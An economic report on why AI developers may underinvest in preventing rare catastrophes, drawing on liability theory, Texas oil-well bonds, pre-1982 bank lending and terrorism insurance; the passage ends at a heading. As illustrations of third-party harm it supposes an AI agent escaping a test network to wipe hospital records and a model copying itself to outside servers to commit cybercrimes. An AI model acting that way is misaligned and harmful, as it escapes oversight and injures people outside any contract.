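# Market failure arguments that AI developers underinvest in preventing rare catastrophic failures

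## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

A market failure occurs when people and firms each act in their own interest and society ends up worse off than it could have been. In the textbook case, a factory saves money by dumping waste in a river, and the people downstream bear the harm. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some economists, lawyers and AI researchers think these companies spend too little on preventing rare, very large failures because most of the loss would fall on others.

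The argument concerns tail failures, which have a low probability and cause very large harm, and in particular those that hurt third parties, people who have no contract with the developer or its customers. This is narrower than the complaint that AI companies neglect safety. Someone can hold the view and still agree that markets reward everyday reliability. For example, a developer whose model keeps inventing court cases will lose its law-firm customers even if no regulator intervenes.

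Proponents give four reasons why developers would spend too little on preventing rare catastrophic failures: the harm falls on third parties, bankruptcy limits what owners can lose, people discount disasters that have never happened, and developers who delay lose ground to rivals. In *The limits of liability* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls the harm to third parties the primary market failure in AI, though not the only one. He argues that developers and their customers capture most of the benefit of more capable AI, while third parties, who have no choice in the matter, bear most of the risk.

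### Externalities and efficient care

Weil's point is about an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent (a model that can operate computers by itself) on a badly sealed network, and the agent gets out and wipes a hospital's records. The developer chose how well to seal the network, but the hospital, which never bought anything from the developer, bears most of the damage.

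Economists use "care" to mean what a firm spends, in money or delay, to make an accident less likely or less harmful. Care is efficient at the level where one more dollar of it prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm to everyone, and some accidents will still happen at that level. Suppose each extra week of testing before a release costs $1 million, and the first week prevents $5 million of expected harm, the second $2 million, the third $1 million and the fourth $300,000. The efficient choice is to stop after the third week.

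*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), a survey of the economics of accident law, gives the general form of the argument. If a firm spends x on care, the chance of an accident is p(x) and the harm is h, then the efficient level of care is the x that minimizes x + p(x)h. A firm that always had to pay h in full would have that sum as its own cost, so it would choose the same x. Profit-seeking therefore leads to too little care only if something keeps the firm from having to pay for the full harm.

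### Customers and strangers

Prices can correct much of the underinvestment when the people at risk are the developer's customers. Shavell notes that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a riskier one, which gives the seller the right incentive even without liability. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of a company that buys a coding agent from a developer, and the agent introduces a bug that shuts down a core technology platform. The loss could be enormous, but the company can demand a warranty beforehand or switch to another developer afterwards.

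Trout's example of harm to strangers is a model, still in testing, that copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims could not have protected themselves by refusing to buy the product or by negotiating a contract. Trout reviews mostly theoretical work and concludes that market forces do more to discourage accidents that harm customers than accidents that harm outsiders. He recommends a carefully designed insurance mandate and works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the argument's conclusion, but his claim about market forces rests on an older literature about ordinary products.

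Trout reports that the less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further firms' care tends to fall below the efficient level. Care can also exceed that level when products are close substitutes and firms compete on safety.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI supply chain in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer-service chatbots. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, cost the agencies money, and safety training makes them rarer. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The provider may invest too little because it bargains over access fees and recovers only part of what its safety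 work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy restricts the model to lower-impact errors and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so the result supports the concession about everyday reliability but does not test the claim about tail failures.

### Society's gain and the owners' gain

A simple comparison makes the disagreement about tail failures easier to locate. Take a single precaution. Each year society gains

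Δp × H

from it, where Δp is the fall in the yearly chance of an accident and H is the harm the accident would do to everyone. The developer's owners gain

Δp′ × [q × min(H, A) + (1 − q) × R]

where Δp′ is the fall in the chance as they perceive it, q the chance that they have to pay for the harm, A the most they can lose, and R the business they lose if they do not have to pay. The expression min(H, A) means whichever of the two is smaller. Owners who care only about profit take the precaution if their gain exceeds c + d, where c is its cost and d the profit that goes to rivals because of the delay.

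The core of the argument comes from *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983). A firm with assets y spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident causing harm h. If an accident happens, the firm is sued with probability q, so it minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y). Shavell proves that the firm takes efficient care only if a suit is certain and its assets cover the harm; otherwise it takes less. He thought both conditions could easily fail, because large firms can do more damage than they are worth and victims may not sue when a harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source. An extension of the model allows firms to misjudge the size of the harm. The comparison used here instead allows them to misjudge its probability, and adds terms for lost business and delay.

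| Term | Meaning | Base example |
|---|---|---|
| Δp | Fall in the yearly chance of an accident | 0.05 percentage points (from 0.10% to 0.05%) |
| Δp′ | The same fall as the owners perceive it | Equal to Δp |
| H | Harm to everyone | $2 trillion |
| q | Chance that the owners have to pay | 1 |
| A | The most the owners can lose | $130 billion or $1 trillion |
| R | Business lost if they do not have to pay | No effect while q is 1 |
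| c | Cost of the precaution | $200 million a year |
| d | Profit lost to rivals through delay | 0 |

With these numbers, society gains 0.0005 × $2 trillion, or $1 billion a year, from a precaution that costs $200 million. Owners who can lose only $130 billion gain 0.0005 × $130 billion, or $65 million, so they skip the precaution. Owners who can lose $1 trillion gain $500 million, so they take it. The precaution is worth more to owners than it costs only if they can lose more than $400 billion.

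The richer owners still take less than efficient care. They would turn down the same precaution at $700 million, although society would come out $300 million ahead. They would also turn down the $200 million version if they believed that it lowered the yearly chance of disaster by less than 0.02 percentage points, as people prone to disaster myopia (treating the chance of a rare disaster as zero when none has happened recently) might. They would do the same if delay would lose them more than $300 million to competitors, or if the chance of having to pay fell below 40% and they would lose no business if they didn't have to pay.

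At least one AI developer has had an A above $1 trillion. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) put its market value at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of the first day, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) put it at about $2 trillion earlier that day. At the closing value, the owners' gain in the base example would be $875 million, not far short of society's. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, would then explain little of any shortfall in care for a harm of this size. It would explain more for a smaller developer or a larger harm. Market value also measures only what shareholders stand to lose. Victims could not count on collecting that amount, since much of it rests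 on expected future profits that a disaster might wipe out.

This is a simplification. Real accidents vary in size, and a firm that pays damages usually loses business as well. The comparison also holds q fixed, but under negligence a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required, so taking the precaution may free it from paying and give it a further reason to act. The comparison covers how carefully a developer builds a system, but not whether it should build the system at all. It also leaves out the point, stressed by Weil, that safety research is a public good, which other developers can use without paying for it. A discovery that made every company's models safer would be worth more to society than the reduction in one company's risk.

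### How strong the evidence is

Of the published statements of this problem, the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came from the most widely endorsed process. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the report with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They list market failures among the challenges of managing AI risk, writing cautiously that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the socially optimal level of risk reduction. Firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential AI harms fall on third parties. A company that delays a release for more testing also risks losing market share to a less cautious one. The report's authors are uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with these problems.

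Bengio and colleagues do not claim much direct evidence. They support the general point about incentives with work on environmental policy, tobacco regulation and corporate short-termism, and the point about competition mainly with policy papers and theoretical models of development races. They do not estimate what developers spend on care or what efficient care would cost. Their example of harm to third parties is AI-generated intimate imagery made without consent, which is a real externality but a frequent harm to individuals rather than a rare catastrophic failure. They note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, with limited evidence so far on how well these work over time.

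One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey of 272 experts, stated the problem much less cautiously. The participant described developers' position as "privatized profits but socialized harms" and pointed out that nobody would hold a company liable after human extinction. In the terms above, H then exceeds any A, and q is zero. This describes the extreme case clearly, but it is one person's reasoning and not a finding of the survey.

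### What the optimists reply

The argument has to explain why competition would make AI developers underinvest in safety when it doesn't have this effect throughout the economy. In her talk *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on AI, says that markets, liability law and regulation ordinarily give firms reason to make safe products, and that competition pushes safety below the social optimum only where those incentives are too weak. Optimists about AI think the incentives are strong enough, or soon will be, but they dispute different parts of the comparison between firms' incentives and the social optimum.

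Contracts raise q for harm to customers, who can insist on compensation terms in advance. Courts can also raise q for harm to people who have no contract with the company. Reputation raises R, since a company that escapes damages may still lose its clients. An insurer that can observe a company's care will charge a premium that follows the expected harm, which replaces the owners' guess at Δp′ with a professional estimate. Insurance also effectively raises A if the policy covers more than the owners could pay.

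Another reply is that competition can reduce d. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that the way his company competes can set off a "race to the top" on safety. If careful developers win customers, d shrinks and could even turn negative, so that care pays for itself. A Fortune profile of the company put the commercial version in a heading, "Safety leads to sales". Sales are good evidence about the safety that buyers want for themselves, but weaker evidence about protection for strangers, which buyers have less reason to pay for.

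The size of safety budgets does not show whether developers underinvest in preventing rare catastrophic failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, describes developers as investing heavily in research on making models behave as intended and in red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It also says that no more than fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that arise when many AI agents interact. The underinvestment argument would predict large safety budgets alongside little work on one kind of failure, but a young field might show the same pattern because few people are trained in it. The proposal's remedy is insurance, on the precedent of fire insurers that encouraged safer building materials and an insurers' institute that pushed carmakers to fit automatic emergency braking.

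Nobody can yet measure Δp for a frontier model with any confidence, so nobody can calculate the efficient level of care and compare a developer's accounts with it. But outsiders can observe whether firms behave differently when one term changes. No AI accident has yet done harm on the scale of the base example, so this report uses oil and gas wells, bank lending, a software outage and nuclear power, where the record is longer, to show how individual terms worked. It then examines Anthropic's safety pledge, the lawsuits against developers, the intrusions of 2026 and Anthropic's prospectus to see whether the same terms influence AI developers.

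## Bankruptcy and care: oil and gas wells in Texas

When a company does more damage than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and its victims bear the rest. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages a court would award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this prospect affects spending on care. It starts from the observation that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one. The earlier comparison expressed the same idea as min(H, A), the smaller of the harm and the most the owners can lose.

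### Care under strict liability

The model works like Shavell's 1983 one, except that a lawsuit is certain. Each extra dollar of care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x), by less than the dollar before it. Under strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused however careful one was, the firm picks the spending on care, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

whereas efficient care minimises x + p(x) × H.

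The firm stops spending when one more dollar of care would lower its expected damages by less than a dollar. Suppose its assets, A, are half the harm, H. At the efficient level of care, the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm but lowers the damages the firm expects to pay by only 50 cents, so the firm stops before reaching that level. The same is true whenever A is below H, because the last dollar then saves the firm only A/H dollars.

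In the base example, spending $200 million a year on care halves the chance of a $2 trillion accident, from 0.10% to 0.05%. If every further $200 million halves it again, the firm keeps spending until its expected yearly damages, p(x) × min(H, A), fall to $289 million, which is $200 million divided by the natural logarithm of 2. Beyond that point, another dollar of care reduces expected damages by less than a dollar.

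With no care at all, the expected harm is $2 billion a year. Efficient care reduces it to $289 million, which takes about 2.8 halvings and costs $559 million. Owners with $1 trillion to lose start from expected damages of $1 billion, so they need one fewer halving to reach $289 million and spend only $359 million. Owners with $130 billion to lose spend nothing, because their expected damages start at $130 million, already below $289 million. The same is true of anyone with less than $289 billion to lose. The earlier threshold for taking the precaution was higher, at $400 billion, because owners then had to buy all of it or none.

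Shavell proves that the pattern is general. Under strict liability, a firm with very low assets takes no care, and above some level of assets, firms with more assets take more care.

### Care under negligence

Negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that takes the care the law requires owes nothing if an accident happens. Under strict liability, care only makes a payout less likely. Shavell assumes that courts require the efficient level of care.

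In the example, a firm that meets the standard pays $559 million for care and owes nothing after an accident. If its owners have $1 trillion to lose, falling short of the standard would cost them at least about $650 million, with $359 million going to care and the rest to expected damages. They therefore meet the standard, whereas under strict liability they would spend $200 million less on care.

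Carelessness becomes cheaper for the firm only when A drops below about $736 billion, or 37% of the harm. At that point spending on care falls abruptly from $559 million to $270 million, and below it the firm behaves as it would under strict liability. The threshold is below the harm because, if the firm's assets equalled the harm, the cheapest careless option would cost as much as efficient care plus all the remaining expected damages, so taking the required care would be much cheaper.

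Owners with $130 billion to lose take no care under either rule. The result for the richer owners also depends on courts knowing what efficient care is and whether a firm took it, which is hard with a new technology.

### Entering the business and buying insurance

Limited assets also affect whether a firm enters a dangerous business at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses because the utility itself has only $100 million to lose. In the AI example, a developer whose owners can lose $130 billion will operate the risky system if it expects to earn more than $130 million a year from it, even though the expected harm is $2 billion.

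A negligence rule does not solve this problem, even for a rich firm. With efficient care, the system costs society $559 million in care and $289 million in remaining expected harm, so it is worth running only if its yearly benefits exceed about $850 million. A careful developer never pays for the remaining harm, so it will run the system whenever the yearly benefits exceed $559 million.

A firm has less reason to insure itself against damages larger than its assets, because part of the premium would pay for damages it would otherwise never bear. If the person with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, that part would be seven-tenths. Shavell shows that people who care only about average returns won't buy such insurance, though people who dislike risk still will if they have enough to lose.

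If the state makes insurance compulsory, the effect on care depends on whether insurers can observe what the firm does. If they can, they charge careful firms less, and the firm takes efficient care. If they can't, the premium doesn't vary with care, so a fully insured firm has no reason to take any. It may take less care than an uninsured firm, which at least risks its own assets. The effect of any insurance requirement for AI would also depend on what insurers can observe.

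*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers another remedy, barring anyone with too few assets from the activity. This keeps out the people who would take the least care, but also some whose activity would do more good than harm, so Shavell finds that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the harm itself.

### When a poorer firm takes more care

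Shavell's 1986 model treats care as an effort that leaves the firm's bank balance alone. Companies usually pay for safety in money, and that money comes out of the pot that victims could seize. A firm that cannot cover the harm then minimises

x + p(x) × (A − x)

If the firm saves a dollar on care, that dollar goes to victims with probability p(x). A dollar of care therefore costs the owners only 1 − p(x) dollars on average. Beard (1990) and later Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest showed that this discount can lead a firm near bankruptcy to take more care than a solvent one.

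The discount matters when accidents are likely. If the chance of an accident under efficient care were 30%, the owners would get a 30% discount, and a firm whose remaining assets covered between 70% and 100% of the harm would take too much care. Tail failures are much less likely. In the AI example, the chance under efficient care is about 0.014%, so the discount is roughly a seventieth of a cent on the dollar. The firm would take too much care only if its remaining assets fell short of the $2 trillion harm by less than $289 million, which is unlikely. Shavell also notes, in a footnote to his 2005 article, that the effect matters less the lower the probability of harm.

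Shavell's model holds the size of the accident fixed, and the underinvestment gets worse if the model also includes precautions that make accidents smaller instead of rarer. Suppose a system for shutting down a runaway AI agent within minutes would cut the harm from an accident from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. Owners with $130 billion to lose would gain nothing from the system, because they would lose the full $130 billion either way. They would pay for it only if it could bring the harm below $130 billion.

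### The Texas bond rule

Texas has thousands of small oil and gas operators, many of whom could not pay for the damage their wells might do. A well that has stopped producing needs to be plugged, or sealed, so that it does not contaminate groundwater or leak methane. If the operator disappears without doing this, the state is left with an "orphan" well.

*Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, by the economist Judson Boomhower, gives a rough estimate that an orphan well does about $120,000 of damage, mostly to groundwater. Boomhower warns that the figure depends on many strong assumptions. It is still large compared with the revenue of the operators involved, two-fifths of whom took in less than about $86,000 a year.

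In June 2001 Texas passed a law that made every operator provide financial security. McFarland explains in *RRC Sunset Review Part III* that an operator can put up cash, a letter of credit or a bond, which is a promise by another company to pay a set amount if the operator does not plug its wells. That company is risking its own money, so it assesses the operator first. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums by the operator's ability to cover environmental costs and its history of safe operation. An operator with few assets therefore had to pay for the risk it posed before any accident happened.

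Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered introduction to measure its effects. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas in the state, assigns each operator a month for renewing its yearly licence, and the new requirement applied from the first renewal after February 2002. Operators therefore became subject to it in batches over twelve months, in an order they could not choose, so Boomhower could compare the output of operators who already had bonds with that of operators not yet subject to the rule. He also checked whether exits jumped when the rule took effect.

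The table gives his estimates of the share of operators leaving the industry each year, with years running from March to February.

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 (rule comes in) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

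Many of the smallest operators left, while the largest hardly reacted. This is what one would expect if only the small operators had been relying on bankruptcy. Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the exit rate across operators of all sizes by 5 to 7 percentage points in the year it took effect. There was no similar jump in exits among producers in neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such rule change.

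Output fell by about 5% among the smallest four-fifths of operators once they had bonds. Licence renewals in the surrounding years had no measurable effect on output, so the paperwork was not the cause. The smallest three-fifths of operators also transferred 15.6% of their leases, the parcels on which they drilled, to other operators in the year the rule took effect, compared with 9.0% in adjacent years. The share barely changed for the largest fifth. Larger firms with better environmental records took over most of the production that small operators gave up, though some high-cost production stopped.

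Departing operators left behind about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. When operators are weighted by the number of leases they held, orphan wells per lease fell by 76% among the smallest four-fifths, and violations of water-protection rules fell by a third. The largest operators showed no clear change in either. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled escapes of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% with Louisiana as the comparison.

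The blowout result bears most directly on rare accidents, but it is also the weakest. Boomhower could not reliably match half of the blowout records to operators through their drilling permits, so he measured the fall in blowouts for the whole state rather than by firm size. He also dates the change from June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before anyone had to post a bond. Operators may well have prepared early, but other things could have changed too. He checked the other regulations that Texas introduced around that time and found them mostly procedural.

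The American Economic Association notes that many small drillers cut production and that those with the worst records left the market. Some of the improvement therefore came from careful firms replacing careless ones, so it does not show that each operator became more careful. This change fits Shavell's point about entering a dangerous business at least as well as his point about care.

### Ways around liability

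A firm can also lower A on purpose. Suppose a company worth $100 million borrows $90 million, pledges everything it owns as security and pays the money out to its shareholders. If an accident then bankrupts it, the lender collects first and the victims share the remaining $10 million. The shareholders already have their $90 million. Che and Spier analysed this strategy in 2008. If the company had invested the borrowed money instead, its owners would still have $100 million at stake, but the lender would still be paid before the victims.

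Boomhower assumes in his theoretical model that firms cannot escape in this way. The assumption is reasonable in Texas because the state's claim for environmental costs ranks ahead of secured lenders' claims. Victims of an AI accident would have no such priority unless a legislature gave it to them.

A company can also avoid liability by transferring a dangerous asset to a poorer owner. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. A company with plenty of assets cannot avoid that bill by going bankrupt, but the buyer of an old well might. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to firms with lower revenue. After a transfer, the wells produced about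 as much as similar wells, but their owners were less likely to plug them.

Their finding weakens the contrast between careful large firms and careless small ones, since a large firm may keep its own record clean by selling its worst wells. It also suggests looking at who ends up holding a risk as well as who created it. An AI developer might similarly place a hazardous project in a subsidiary with little money. Courts sometimes make the parent company pay in such cases, which is one of the remedies Shavell lists.

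### From drillers to AI developers

Boomhower believes his results apply outside oil and gas. UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation* quotes him as saying that policies of this kind "are an important regulatory tool in dangerous industries". The study is good evidence that firms respond to A, but much weaker evidence about how a frontier developer would respond to the chance of a catastrophe.

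An operator that orphans a well knows that the well will need plugging and roughly what that will cost, and decides to leave the bill to others. A developer that underinvests in preventing a rare catastrophic failure is instead taking a risk that will probably never materialize. Blowouts are also accidents, but the Texas records contain 533 of them since 1990, so an insurer can learn which operators are dangerous, whereas no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

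The sums are also very different. A third party could guarantee the cost of plugging a well, but a company guaranteeing $2 trillion of damages would itself be judgment-proof unless it had at least that much in assets.

The large drillers did not react to the rule because they could already pay for the harm their wells were likely to do. A frontier developer would be in the same position with a $5 billion accident, but it would be closer to the owner of a single old well with a $20 trillion accident, because it could not pay for the damage.

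### What Anthropic's owners could lose

Anthropic's A could be either of two very different amounts. The newsletter thezvi, which went through the company's share prospectus, reported that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. The $130 billion in the base example is roughly the sum of the two. The Korea Times reported that Anthropic raised another $107 billion in November by selling shares, including $26 billion in a private sale to companies such as Google and Nvidia. If Anthropic had spent and earned nothing in between, it would then have had about $239 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar of a $2 trillion harm.

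Victims might get less than that. The newsletter quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. If the suppliers claimed all of it in a bankruptcy and ranked equally with the victims, the victims would get 10 cents instead of 12. The suppliers would probably claim less, since they could rent the computers to someone else. The cash will also run down. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, estimate that the $81.3 billion from the public share sale would cover about one year of computing costs.

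The owners could lose far more, as much as $1.76 trillion at the first day's closing price, according to the Turkish news report *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (TRT Haber, 2026). Cirrone and Chu's lower figure of $1.3 trillion probably leaves out shares that employees and others are entitled to but do not yet hold.

Victims could collect more of this value if the business survived, because a bankruptcy court could then give them shares in it and they would not be limited to the cash. Shavell's model has a single figure for assets, so it does not separate what owners lose from what victims collect. In a listed company, how much care the owners want to pay for depends on what they could lose, while victims are paid from what remains after the accident.

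The next table shows how much the choice between the two figures matters. It assumes that liability is strict, that a lawsuit is certain, and that care affects the chance of an accident in the same way as before.

| Harm | Efficient care per year | Care if owners can lose $130 billion | Care if owners can lose $1.76 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $159 million | None | $159 million |
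| $2 trillion | $559 million | None | $522 million |
| $20 trillion | $1,223 million | None | $522 million |

Using Anthropic's cash as A implies that its owners would pay for no care at all. If A is the market value instead, their care is efficient for a $500 billion harm and close to efficient for a $2 trillion one, where the shortfall costs society only about $2 million a year. Under negligence, their care would be efficient for any harm up to about $4.8 trillion.

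For a $20 trillion harm, the company's valuation helps much less. The owners still spend $522 million, because their own loss is the same as before. That leaves $3.3 billion a year of expected harm, compared with $0.3 billion under efficient care. Doubling the company's value would add only $200 million to their spending. The bankruptcy argument therefore depends on how bad an AI accident could be, so people who accept the whole model can still disagree about the argument.

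Valuations also change, as Anthropic's did on its first day of trading. If the company lost nine-tenths of its value, its owners would have $176 billion at stake, and in the example they would stop paying for care. A developer may therefore become more dangerous when it gets into financial trouble, even if its models and staff stay the same.

Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and the newsletter reports that their special share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A pension fund can spread its money over thousands of companies, but most of the founders' wealth is presumably in this one. People who dislike risk take more care when they have a lot to lose. In Shavell's model, a risk-averse person with enough assets to cover the harm would presumably take more than efficient care under strict liability. This effect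 weakens as insiders sell, and TRT Haber reported that insiders other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings as soon as trading began.

### When no shareholder survives

Human extinction differs because share prices cannot discourage a company from risking it. Suppose two developers are identical except that one takes a yearly risk of extinction in order to earn 5% more profit. Its shareholders do better if everyone survives. Extinction would make shares in both companies worthless, along with government bonds and cash, so an investor would give up profit and gain no protection by avoiding the reckless company. Its shares therefore sell for more. The newsletter makes the same point about Anthropic's securities: if its AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically".

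In an ordinary catastrophe, by contrast, someone who held bonds instead of shares ends up better off. That possibility lowers the share price beforehand, which gives the owners a reason to pay for care.

Investors want to stay alive, but selling their shares does not make them safer, because someone else buys the shares and the company carries on. Widespread fear of extinction might lead people to spend their money sooner, lowering the price of every long-term investment. Shares in careful and reckless developers would both fall, so the market would still not favour the careful ones. If Anthropic's founders take extra care to avoid extinction, it will be because they value their own lives and other people's, and a market value of $1.76 trillion gives them no further reason to do so.

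One of Shavell's remedies for the judgment-proof problem is direct regulation of safety, which does not depend on what a company can pay after it causes harm. He points out that regulation is only as good as the regulator's rules, and that it does not make a company that follows them pay for the harm it still causes.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles model how regulation and liability might work together when nobody knows beforehand how much harm an algorithm will do to outsiders. Liability alone produces the social optimum if developers have to pay for all of that harm, but not if their liability is limited. A developer with limited liability keeps the profit if the algorithm turns out well and can lose no more than its assets if it turns out badly, so it will release some algorithms that are too dangerous to be worth it.

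Mandatory testing and regulatory approval also fall short of the optimum when used without liability. Combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to the optimum, even when liability is limited, as long as testing is cheap. That condition is hard to meet for tail failures. A failure with a 0.1% chance of happening each year may never show up in a test, and a developer that has never seen one may doubt that it can happen.

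## Ignoring disasters that have not happened: bank lending before 1982

In the 1970s the big international banks lent heavily to developing countries. Four decades had passed since the last wave of national defaults, and few bankers who remembered it were still working. In August 1982 a debt crisis broke out. That December, nine major American banks had claims on Brazil worth 49% of their capital, which absorbs a bank's losses, and claims on Mexico worth another 45%. Eight of the ten largest American banks had lent five struggling countries more than their total shareholders' equity, and three of those banks had lent more than twice their equity.

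In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking*, Guttentag and Herring (1986) report these figures and try to explain them. They define disaster myopia as a systematic tendency to underestimate the chance of a rare and very damaging shock. They had argued in 1984 that financial systems grow more vulnerable during long periods without such a shock, and they used bank lending as a detailed case.

They had also warned of trouble beforehand. In May 1980 they wrote that a shock seemed increasingly likely, because several debtor countries were in worse financial shape and a few big banks held more and more of the debt. In June 1981 they argued in a debate with Jack Guenther of Citibank that a global debt crisis was looming. Outsiders could therefore see the danger while the banks were still lending.

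### How bankers came to ignore the risk

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall an example, a habit that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. A banker who has never seen a country default takes the possibility less seriously with each year that passes without a default. Busy managers also treat the chance of a disaster as zero once their estimate of it falls below some low level, which Guttentag and Herring call the threshold heuristic.

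Together, these habits can lead bankers to gradually underestimate a risk and then ignore it completely. Suppose a bank's managers ignore any disaster they think has less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year, and twenty years without a wave of defaults lower their estimate of that risk from 3% to 0.9%. They then stop preparing for one.

Experience before 1982 encouraged banks to ignore the risk of a disaster. From 1971 to 1980 Citibank lost an average of 0.29% on its foreign loans and 0.70% on its domestic ones, so foreign lending looked safer. Foreign bonds sold in the United States in the 1920s had also looked safe, since no major default occurred from 1920 to 1930. But by 1937, 84% of the bonds issued in those years were at least partly in default.

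Loan officers had little reason to look harder at the risk of default. A consultant told Guttentag and Herring that most large American banks tied incentive pay to annual performance, and officers often changed jobs. If a wave of defaults has a 2% chance of starting each year, an officer who stays three years has a 94% chance of leaving before one happens. Even an officer who judged the odds correctly would gain by making the loans.

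Senior bank managers kept loans short-term, expecting to stop renewing them at the first sign of trouble and be repaid before a default. One well-informed bank can do this, but a country cannot repay all its lenders at once. The banks could also hope for a government rescue, especially if they had all lent to the same countries and would fail together.

Competition made it less profitable for banks to allow for rare defaults. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a wave of defaults that would destroy half the value of a loan. A lender needs an extra percentage point of interest to cover that risk, but a rival that ignores it can charge a point less and may look more profitable for decades. Between 1973 and 1980, an average of 66 institutions a year entered the market for large international loans for the first time. In a 1982 survey by the Group of 30, a body of bankers and officials,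 70% of respondents said aggressive pricing by new entrants was a very important source of pressure on lending margins. In the comparison between society's gain and the owners' gain, one firm's disaster myopia raises d, the profit that a more careful firm loses to its rivals.

### Had the banks really forgotten?

Guttentag and Herring admit they cannot prove that disaster myopia occurred, even after a crisis. A sensible gamble can still end badly, so the losses do not show that anyone misjudged the odds. Short-term pay and the hope of a rescue could also, by themselves, have led banks to lend too much.

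Later evidence suggests that banks took past defaults into account more than the theory implies. Ozler (1992), in *Have Commercial Banks Ignored History?*, found that the defaults of the 1930s and postwar repayment problems had a statistically significant effect on countries' loan terms. Ozler reports that in the 1970s past defaulters paid higher interest margins than other borrowers, except newly independent countries, which paid as much. So banks apparently did not assume that a country was safe just because it had no bad record.

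These results are evidence against the idea that banks simply forgot past defaults, but they do not show that banks charged enough. A bank can charge past defaulters more than other countries and still charge every country too little to cover a year in which many default together. Guttentag and Herring thought that banks found the risk of simultaneous defaults especially hard to judge. They also cite Edwards, who used interest margins to estimate how likely lenders thought a default was. Between 1976 and 1980, the perceived chance of default fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay and rose significantly only for Venezuela, although debts were growing and interest rates had become more volatile.

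### Terrorism insurance before and after September 2001

Insurers, who assess risk for a living, made a similar mistake about terrorism. According to *Insuring against a Pandemic* (Doyle 2020), most standard commercial property policies in the United States covered terrorism before September 2001, sometimes without mentioning it. Trout adds that insurers typically charged nothing extra for this cover, and that American insurers changed little after earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion.

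Walter Knorr, who ran Chicago's finances, told a Senate committee that the city had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of separate war and terrorism liability cover for its two main airports (Knorr 2001, *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*). The insurer cancelled the policy after the September 11 attacks, and renewing it would have cost $6.95 million for only $150 million of cover.

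An insurer paying out in full would break even at the old price only if payouts came no more than once in 6,000 years, and at the new price if they came about once every 22 years. Myopia was not the only reason the price rose, because insurers also learned something from the attacks about what terrorists could do, and the attacks left them short of capital. But the price of each dollar of cover rose nearly 280-fold, so the earlier price had probably included almost nothing for an attack on this scale.

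Doyle says that reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, then withdrew from terrorism risk and that commercial insurers stopped covering it. Congress created a federal backstop in November 2002. Trout concludes from this and other cases that insurers price rare disasters reasonably well once they recognise them, but fail badly with disasters they have not considered.

### What a clean record can show

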